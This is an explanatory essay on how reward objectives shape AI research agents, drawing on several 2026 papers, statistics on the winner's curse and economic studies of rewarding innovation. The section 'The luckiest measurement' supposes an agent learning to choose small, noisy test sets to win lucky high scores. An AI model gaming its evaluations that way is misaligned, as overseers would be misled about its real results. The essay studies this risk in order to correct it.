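| Policy | Average result | Total of 20 projects | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 10 | 6.4 |

Training on the average would teach the agent to choose the safe policy, although the risky policy is more than six times as good if people use only the best result. But if the breakthrough were worth 30 points, the risky policy would also have the higher average, at 1.5. So the average can still be the right objective even when one breakthrough can make up for many failures. It is the wrong objective when the score understates what a breakthrough is worth, or when further successes add little value after the first.

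With a pass-or-fail reward and independent attempts, the policy with the highest average success rate also has the best chance of at least one success. These two goals can conflict when the attempts' outcomes are correlated. In the earlier example, hypothesis A has a 20% chance of being true and hypothesis B has a 5% chance. If all 20 teams test A, they all succeed or fail together, so the average success rate and the chance that anyone succeeds are both 20%. If each team picks a hypothesis at random, the average falls to 12.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds rises to 24%.

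Credit for a choice then depends on what the other teams do. If 19 teams are already testing A, a twentieth test of A adds nothing to the chance that someone succeeds. Testing B adds four percentage points, because B is true in 5% of the 80% of cases where A is false. Ordinary training would still favour A.

### A better average with no better ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose improvements to AI training code. A separate system wrote the code for each idea and ran it on graphics processors. In the post-training environment, the ideas had to improve a method for teaching maths to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the pre-training environment, they had to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the loss,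 a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Ideas that failed to run scored zero in both environments.

Si and colleagues used group-relative training on the 30-billion-parameter model that proposed the ideas, with 256 ideas per update in the first environment and 128 in the second.

| Environment | Average reward before | Average reward after | Reward for the unmodified code |
|---|---|---|---|
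| Post-training (40 updates) | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| Pre-training (68 updates) | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend. In the pre-training environment, the model increasingly repeated two simple ideas: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and averaging the small model's parameters over recent checkpoints. Together these made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

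The scale of the reward helps explain this. In the pre-training environment, an idea that ran but changed nothing would score 0.307, and the best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method scored 0.318. Getting a broken idea to run therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as turning a useless idea into the best one. Much of the rise in the average may have come just from more ideas running.

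Three attempted fixes brought no clear gain. Showing the model earlier ideas made little difference. A length bonus kept the reasoning long but didn't raise the total reward, and a penalty for resembling earlier ideas preserved variety without markedly improving results. Si and colleagues stopped these runs early, so the runs are weak evidence that such fixes can't work.

They also tried evolutionary search, which does not change the model's parameters. In each round, the model proposed some variations on ideas that had beaten the original code, and some ideas unlike those it had already tried. The share of variations started at half and grew. Within ten rounds, the best post-training idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the original code and 68.8% for the best entry from students in a Stanford course. The best pre-training idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9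 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

The search used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so these figures don't show that search is better than training. A fairer test compared GPT-5's search with the same number of independent ideas from GPT-5, and search was ahead from the second round onwards. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the 69.4% result in an early round, mostly through careful tuning of settings, and then stopped improving.

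### Giving most of the credit to the best attempt

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective instead. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution it ever finds. In place of the average reward, it maximises the entropic objective

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{\beta R(a)}\big]$$

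where $R(a)$ is the reward for attempt $a$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. When $\beta$ is close to zero, it ranks policies by their average reward. As $\beta$ grows, it comes to rank them by the highest reward they can produce. The credit for an attempt is

$$A(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]} - 1$$

With a fixed $\beta$, a large value made early training unstable, and a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses $\beta$ separately for each group, raising it until the weights have the same entropy as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. The table applies this rule to an invented group of eight attempts with an average reward of 0.5, which gives a $\beta$ of about 5.7.

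| Reward | Attempts | Group-relative credit | Entropic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | +1.89 | +3.71 |
| 0.6 | 2 | +0.47 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.52 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −1.41 | −0.91 |

Group-relative training reinforces every attempt that scores above average, while the entropic objective reinforces only the best one and makes the two attempts that scored 0.6 less likely. The actual method also compares each attempt only with the others, which raises the best attempt's credit to about +9.

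TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. It picks the starting point for new attempts by scoring each stored solution $s$:

$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from solution $s$ has reached, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions with higher rewards of their own. $n(s)$ counts how often the method has already built on $s$, $T$ is the total of these counts over all solutions, and $c$ controls how much the method explores. Because $Q(s)$ is a maximum, one success is enough to keep the method exploring a direction, even if the policy usually abandons it and its average reward is low.

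Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on 25,600 attempts per problem, at a cost of about 500 dollars each.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Same model, 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for a problem posed by Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-processor program, in microseconds | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
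| Programming contest score | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The method did not set a record on a second mathematical inequality, where it reached 0.959, compared with an earlier result of 0.961. On the single-cell data, an evolutionary search with the same model did almost as well as the method, scoring 0.70. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the graphics-processor problem to see which ones mattered.

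| Training objective | Starting point | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed β | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

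Reusing solutions made the largest difference, and the entropic objective hardly helped without it. With reuse, training on the average reward was only slightly better than no training, while the entropic objective cut the runtime by about 40%. Each figure comes from the best program in one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to luck.

The method needs graded rewards. In a group of pass-or-fail projects, all the successes get one score and all the failures another, just as in group-relative training, and a group with no successes still provides no training signal. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name sparse and pass-or-fail rewards as the most important direction for future work. The entropic score also applies to a whole attempt, so it changes how credit is divided among projects but not among the decisions within each project.

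### Discarding ideas that start badly

An attempt that scored 0.6 might be a rough first version of a design that would eventually reach 0.95, yet the entropic objective lowers its probability. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly TTT-Discover narrows its search. They sorted correct solutions into families of algorithms and found that the entropy of the mix had fallen to 0.65 bits by the sixth round, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common families.

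Their alternative trains five small add-ons to the same model and gives a bonus to attempts on which the add-ons disagree, since disagreement suggests the model has seen little similar data. This kept the entropy at about 1.42 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 equally common families, and raised the best reward on three of four math problems. The runs were small, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts per round.

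Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *CURIO*, using models with up to 235 billion parameters. A second network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token, and unlikely tokens earn a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Averaged over three runs, CURIO beat the same training without the bonus on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3%, and equalled the best known result on the sixth. The programs it produced were also more varied in structure, though Feng and colleagues caution that different code doesn't necessarily contain different ideas.

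These gains suggest that focusing on the best attempts can narrow a search too early. But each attempt in these studies received its score soon after it finished. An agent that continues an unpromising research direction for variety may need months to find out whether it was worth continuing.

### The luckiest measurement

The main objection to rewarding the maximum is that the best score is often partly due to a lucky measurement. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a team measures each of 20 ideas once and picks the one with the highest score. The ideas' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the expected results if the true effects and the measurement errors are both normally distributed.

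| Standard deviation of the measurement error | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 |

Noisier measurements raise the winner's measured effect but lower its true effect, on average. When the errors are as large as the real differences, half of the winner's measured effect is luck.

Training on the average doesn't have this bias, because errors that average out to zero add noise without favouring any action. The entropic objective does favour some actions. If an experiment's scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

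$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = \mu + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

The second term rewards variation, so the objective encourages risky ideas. But it rewards measurement error just as much. With $\beta = 5.7$, measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds a bonus of 0.11, while a standard deviation of 0.05 adds less than 0.01. An agent could learn to choose small test sets because they sometimes produce very high scores by chance.

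Repeating the winning experiment corrects the estimate. With errors of 1 point, the new measurement would average 1.32, the winner's true effect, and would add only 5% to the number of experiments. The repeat wouldn't find a better idea that lost through bad luck. It can also distort training if the trainer replaces only the winner's score, because the runner-up's original score averages 1.99 and would then usually be the highest. The trainer should repeat all the leading experiments and score them on the new measurements alone.

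Measuring all 20 ideas twice would select a winner with a true effect of 1.52 rather than 1.32. Testing 40 ideas once would take the same number of experiments and select an equally good winner, but its measured effect would be 3.06, about twice its true effect.

If 20 projects take six months each and the best one's result rests on a single two-week experiment, repeating that experiment adds less than half a percent to the total project time. Having another team repeat the entire project adds 5% and delays the reward by another six months. Neither would remove an error that recurs every time, such as a bug in the shared evaluation code.

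The curse affects some of these results more than others. It doesn't affect a mathematical bound, which has no measurement error. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the winning graphics-processor programs ten times, the programs still beat the best human entry on one type of chip, at 914 microseconds against 1,039. In a second competition, they chose the fastest program on each of three machines of the same type. A different program was fastest on each machine, and none beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin.

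In Si and colleagues' post-training environment, each score was the highest accuracy a run reached at any time, and the 69.4% was the highest of about 500 such scores. Luck could easily explain its 0.6-point lead over the best student, but probably not its 21-point lead over the original code. Ning and colleagues saw the same effect when new implementations of winning ideas did worse than the programs that had won.

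### Paying people to take risks

Economists have studied a similar problem in human organisations, where paying for good results can discourage people from trying anything new. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker over two periods and an employer who sees only the results. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do little work.

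Suppose the conventional method succeeds 50% of the time. The new method has a 40% chance of succeeding at first, but if it does, its estimated chance of succeeding again rises to 80%. A worker who tries it, and returns to the conventional method if it fails, can expect

$$0.4 + (0.4 \times 0.8) + (0.6 \times 0.5) = 1.02$$

successes, compared with 1.00 from using the conventional method twice. Exploring is slightly better overall, but it lowers the chance of success in the first period.

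Manso proves that the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays for success in the second period but not for early success. Paying for early success would favour the conventional method. The employer pays most for the results that are the strongest evidence of exploration, much as the hindsight ratio gives more credit to an action that the result makes more likely. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.28 times as likely with exploration as without it, while an early failure is only 1.2 times as likely, so the contract rewards two successes. If a method nearly always fails at first, an early failure can be the stronger evidence, and the best contract may pay for it.

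A series of short contracts can't encourage exploration as cheaply as a long-term contract, and can't encourage it at all if the new method takes much more effort than the conventional one. This is a reason not to reward each two-week investigation for its immediate result. The comparison is imperfect, because a trainer can read an agent's full record and doesn't have to infer exploration from its failures. The employer in Manso's model wants the highest expected profit, so tolerating early failure can make sense even when the right aim is a better average project.

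*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of specific projects, in five-year terms, and its first review is lenient. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually fund a defined project for a shorter period, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant. The study compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and weighted the NIH group to match the investigators' earlier records.

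HHMI funding raised the number of papers its investigators published by an estimated 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%, so each paper was about 40% more likely to reach that top 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but total output grew by about the same proportion, so the average paper was no more likely to do this poorly.

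HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and it may have recognised promise that their records didn't show. It also gives them more money, prestige and freedom to change direction, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Security alone may not be enough. The faculty that Tripodi and colleagues followed produced fewer highly cited papers after getting tenure, even though tenure, unlike HHMI funding, doesn't depend on a later review. AI trainers could test these explanations separately by randomly assigning copies of the same agent to early or late evaluation, with equal budgets.
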